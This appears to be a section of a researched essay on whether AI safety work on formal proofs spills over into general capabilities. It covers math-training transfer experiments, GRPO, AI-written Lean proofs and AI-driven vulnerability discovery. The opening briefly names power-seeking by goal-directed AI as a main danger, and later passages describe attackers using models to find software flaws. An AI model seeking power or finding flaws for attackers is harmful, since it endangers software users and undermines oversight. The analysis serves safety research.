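Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In the version that Ammann describes, AI would extract hypotheses from the scientific literature and then reason over them, possibly by approximate Bayesian inference. A system without goals has no motive to seek power, which removes one of the main dangers of advanced AI. But people could still use its accurate answers to do harm, such as making a pathogen more infectious.

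ARIA's conditions addressed this second danger, and Bengio was the programme's scientific director when ARIA published them. He was due to discuss applicants' plans with the applicants, including their plans for governance. That connects him with the precautions, but it is only weak evidence of his own view, because the calls state ARIA's position.

Alessandro Abate leads a project on the formal certification of AI agents, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. It belongs to the theoretical part of the toolkit, which develops languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Accepting the grant suggests that he considers the work worthwhile, but it doesn't show how he weighs its benefits against spillover.

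## What the evidence since 2024 shows about spillover

Training a language model on ordinary mathematics can make it better at programming, so spillover is plausible. There is much less evidence about training on formal proofs. General-purpose models have overtaken specialised provers, which suggests that most of the capability has spread from general AI to theorem proving. General models have also made software flaws easy to find, and repairs have not kept up.

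### Whether training on mathematics transfers

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not transferred to other subjects. Transfer seemed to depend more on the training method than on a model's size or design. Gains transferred more with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for right answers, than with supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate worked solutions word by word.

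Finished models differ in many ways, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with one base model, Qwen3-14B, and about 47,000 mathematics examples. They trained some copies to imitate a larger model's solutions, and trained another with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The table gives scores in per cent, and its supervised column is for the copy that imitated the larger model's full chain of thought.

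| Benchmark | Subject | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the programming score by 11 points, while supervised training lowered it by 8. If training on formal proofs brought a similar gain, a project to build a prover would also produce a model that is better at programming.

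The planning result is less impressive than it looks. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would beat 10.7%, so the base model was probably failing to answer in the expected form. Either kind of training could fix that without teaching the model anything about planning. This also distorts the index that Huan and colleagues use to sum up transfer:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on mathematics)

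The relative gain is the rise in score divided by the base score. With reinforcement learning, it is 511% for planning and 37% for programming, so the average mostly reflects the planning benchmark, which is doubtful. The programming score is better evidence.

Reinforcement learning also changed the model less than supervised training did. Huan and colleagues used the KL divergence to measure how far each copy's next-word probabilities had moved from the base model's. On MATH500, the divergence was 0.084 after reinforcement learning and 0.372 after supervised training on solutions without the chain of thought. The words that reinforcement learning made more or less likely included connectives such as "but" and "so". A small change in how a model links one step to the next could plausibly help in any subject that needs long arguments.

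All of this evidence concerns problems in ordinary notation, and training on formal proofs could transfer better or worse. A Lean proof is a kind of program, so practice at writing Lean proofs might help with programming in particular. But much of what a prover learns may be the contents of Lean's libraries, which are of little use elsewhere.

Khaitan (2026), in *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, did train a model on formal mathematics, using 3,431 tasks from 141 Lean projects, and tested it on 645 tasks from 27 other projects. Training raised the share of complete proofs from 11% to 20%, and the share of statements that agreed with the project's own version from 30% to 39%. But every test was in Lean, so the results are compatible with large spillover or none. Repeating Huan and colleagues' experiment with machine-checked proofs instead of their mathematics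 problems would be much more informative.

### The history of GRPO

Training methods can spread even if the skills themselves do not. For reinforcement learning, Huan and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* in February 2024. Shao and colleagues wanted a small model to solve school and competition problems in ordinary notation. For each problem, GRPO has the model write a group of answers and gives each one a reward r. It then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

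A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers, and the two correct ones earn a reward of 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Earlier methods usually trained a second network to estimate how well the model should do. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computing power.

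Nothing in the formula is specific to mathematics. In January 2025 DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, the general reasoning model whose arrival Omohundro both welcomed and feared. DeepSeek rewarded the model for passing programming tests as well as for correct mathematical answers. So a method developed for mathematics was used to train a leading general model within a year.

This is weaker evidence about formal proving, because DeepSeek developed GRPO for informal mathematics and only later, in August 2024, applied it to a Lean prover. DeepSeek's aim throughout was more capable models, so GRPO is also not an example of safety research that ended up advancing capabilities. OpenAI had released its own reasoning model, o1, four months before R1. GRPO probably made such models cheaper and more widely available, but they would have existed without it.

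### Which way capability has flowed

In July 2024, two months after *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Google DeepMind announced AlphaProof, a specialised prover whose training resembled the loop in that paper. A language model translated about a million problems into formal statements, and the prover learned by trying to prove them in Lean. AlphaProof and a separate geometry system together reached silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had to translate the contest problems into Lean first, and some solutions took the system days.

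A year later, general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard, working in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. OpenAI's team of three researchers, who spent two months on the final sprint, said in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* that they had favoured general techniques over tools made for mathematics. Google DeepMind took a more mixed approach, giving its Gemini model extra reinforcement learning that drew partly on theorem-proving data. Work on proving was therefore feeding into a general model, whether those data were formal or informal.

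By 2026 general models were also writing very large formal proofs. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote it in 11 days, largely on its own, in 13 million lines of Lean.

General models have also produced new mathematics, with proof assistants in varying roles. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had an unreleased version of Claude attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The conjecture is that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude raised the known minimum share of those zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, but did not prove the hypothesis then. It found the argument informally, by combining published results, running thousands of numerical checks and having about 60 subagents review one another's work. Claude and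 a staff member also produced a Lean version.

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge had worked with Claude and published the proof as Lean code with a four-page note but no paper. MoveTheNeedle.news (2026), in *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search, which began with a simpler version of the problem, and that Claude supplied a key idea for one of the last steps.

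Lean was essential for establishing that the proof was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recounts that dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines within about a day. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the standard formal statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on this kind of machine checking for proofs too long for anyone to read.

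Three days after Alpöge's release, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that they credited the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. They described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying, so people seem to have done the checking that Lean did for the Riemann hypothesis.

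These models can do a lot with simple prompting. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses an "overhang" of proofs that existing models could already have found. By the time of the post, an earlier Astra model had solved ten open problems, and two other general models had since solved one of the ten in their ordinary chat interfaces. None of these systems resembles the prover confined to mathematics and computer science that Dalrymple and colleagues consider low-risk.

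### Separating cause from correlation

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, it wrote that better scores on hard mathematics reflect stronger general reasoning, which carries over to coding and experiment design. That may be true, but it doesn't show that training on mathematics improves other abilities. High scores could indicate stronger general reasoning even if general progress caused all the improvement in mathematics and training on mathematics improved nothing else.

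OpenAI's records of its own models suggest that gains in general ability cause much of the improvement in mathematics. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of data. He measures this intelligence by log-perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower score is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

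Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that loss on OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Because the test data is code, the loss does not measure skill at proofs. The results in mathematics arrived during this acceleration, as we would expect if general progress in AI also improves theorem proving. Models from a single company can't settle whether it does, but the pattern fits the decline of specialised provers.

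Pachocki also wrote that AI could conceivably bring an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, as soon as 2027. That would be a very serious spillover, because AI that improves pretraining makes every later model more capable. But it would come from general models doing research, and formal proof would probably play a small part, because testing a new training method takes experiments that a proof can rarely replace.

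If AI theorem provers will be built anyway, as ARIA judged when it cancelled its grant, safety work on proving adds little spillover unless it contributes to training general models. Google DeepMind's theorem-proving data did contribute, and Dalrymple hoped ARIA's toolkit would too. Huan and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning, the usual way to train on checkable tasks, is also the most likely to transfer to other tasks.

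### Who gains from cheaper proofs

Proofs about software have become far easier to produce. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues, including Tegmark, published a vericoding benchmark with 12,504 formal specifications. Off-the-shelf language models wrote a program with a valid proof for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in many proof steps automatically, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

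In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Anthropic, working with the formal-methods company Theorem, had used Claude to prove security properties of 123 widely tested open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and check for crashes, and turned each test into a specification that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB. There are roughly 2^512,000,000 such inputs, too many for testing to cover.

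By reusing the tests, Anthropic and Theorem avoided the hard work of deciding what each library should do, but this also narrowed the guarantee, because a library that never crashes can still return wrong answers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries, for single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. The work took a few weeks.

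Most servers and PCs use x86 chips, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported what the two security companies believe is the first published proof to cover a complete run of an ordinary x86 program on Linux. They too combined frontier models with expert guidance.

Trying to prove that code is correct also exposes its flaws. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed across 123 libraries, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalise one of the company's code libraries and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. An attacker could use the same technique to find flaws in someone else's code.

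Attackers rarely need formal proofs. A defender proving a program safe has to show that it behaves acceptably for every input, while an attacker needs only one input for which it doesn't, and can confirm a guess by running the program. An AI model can find such an input by looking for likely weak spots in the code and testing them, without proving anything formally. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws within weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

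By mid-November 2026 the year's count of recorded software vulnerabilities had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI. Clubic also reported that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, which implies that the number of exploited flaws has about doubled too.

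Whether software flaws get fixed depends heavily on who has to fix them. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, according to the security journalist Brian Krebs. But Infosecurity Magazine reported that VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI, and 4,866 more that maintainers had received. About 4% of these flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

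These figures support Ammann's claim that proofs favour defenders, when the claim is limited to proving itself. Formal proof seems to have contributed little to the surge in known flaws, so holding back work on provers would have prevented little of it. But the claim does not extend to the general models that now write the best proofs, since attackers can use them to find flaws. Anthropic's security researchers expect defenders to benefit more eventually, as they did from fuzzing, but say attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

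Verified software can still fail in the parts its proof leaves out. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of the compression library zlib and finding a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. A flaw there could affect many verified programs.

Proofs might help most with the backlog of repairs. AI can write patches much faster than maintainers can check that each one removes the flaw and breaks nothing else. If a patch came with a machine-checked proof of both, the maintainer would only have to read the specification.
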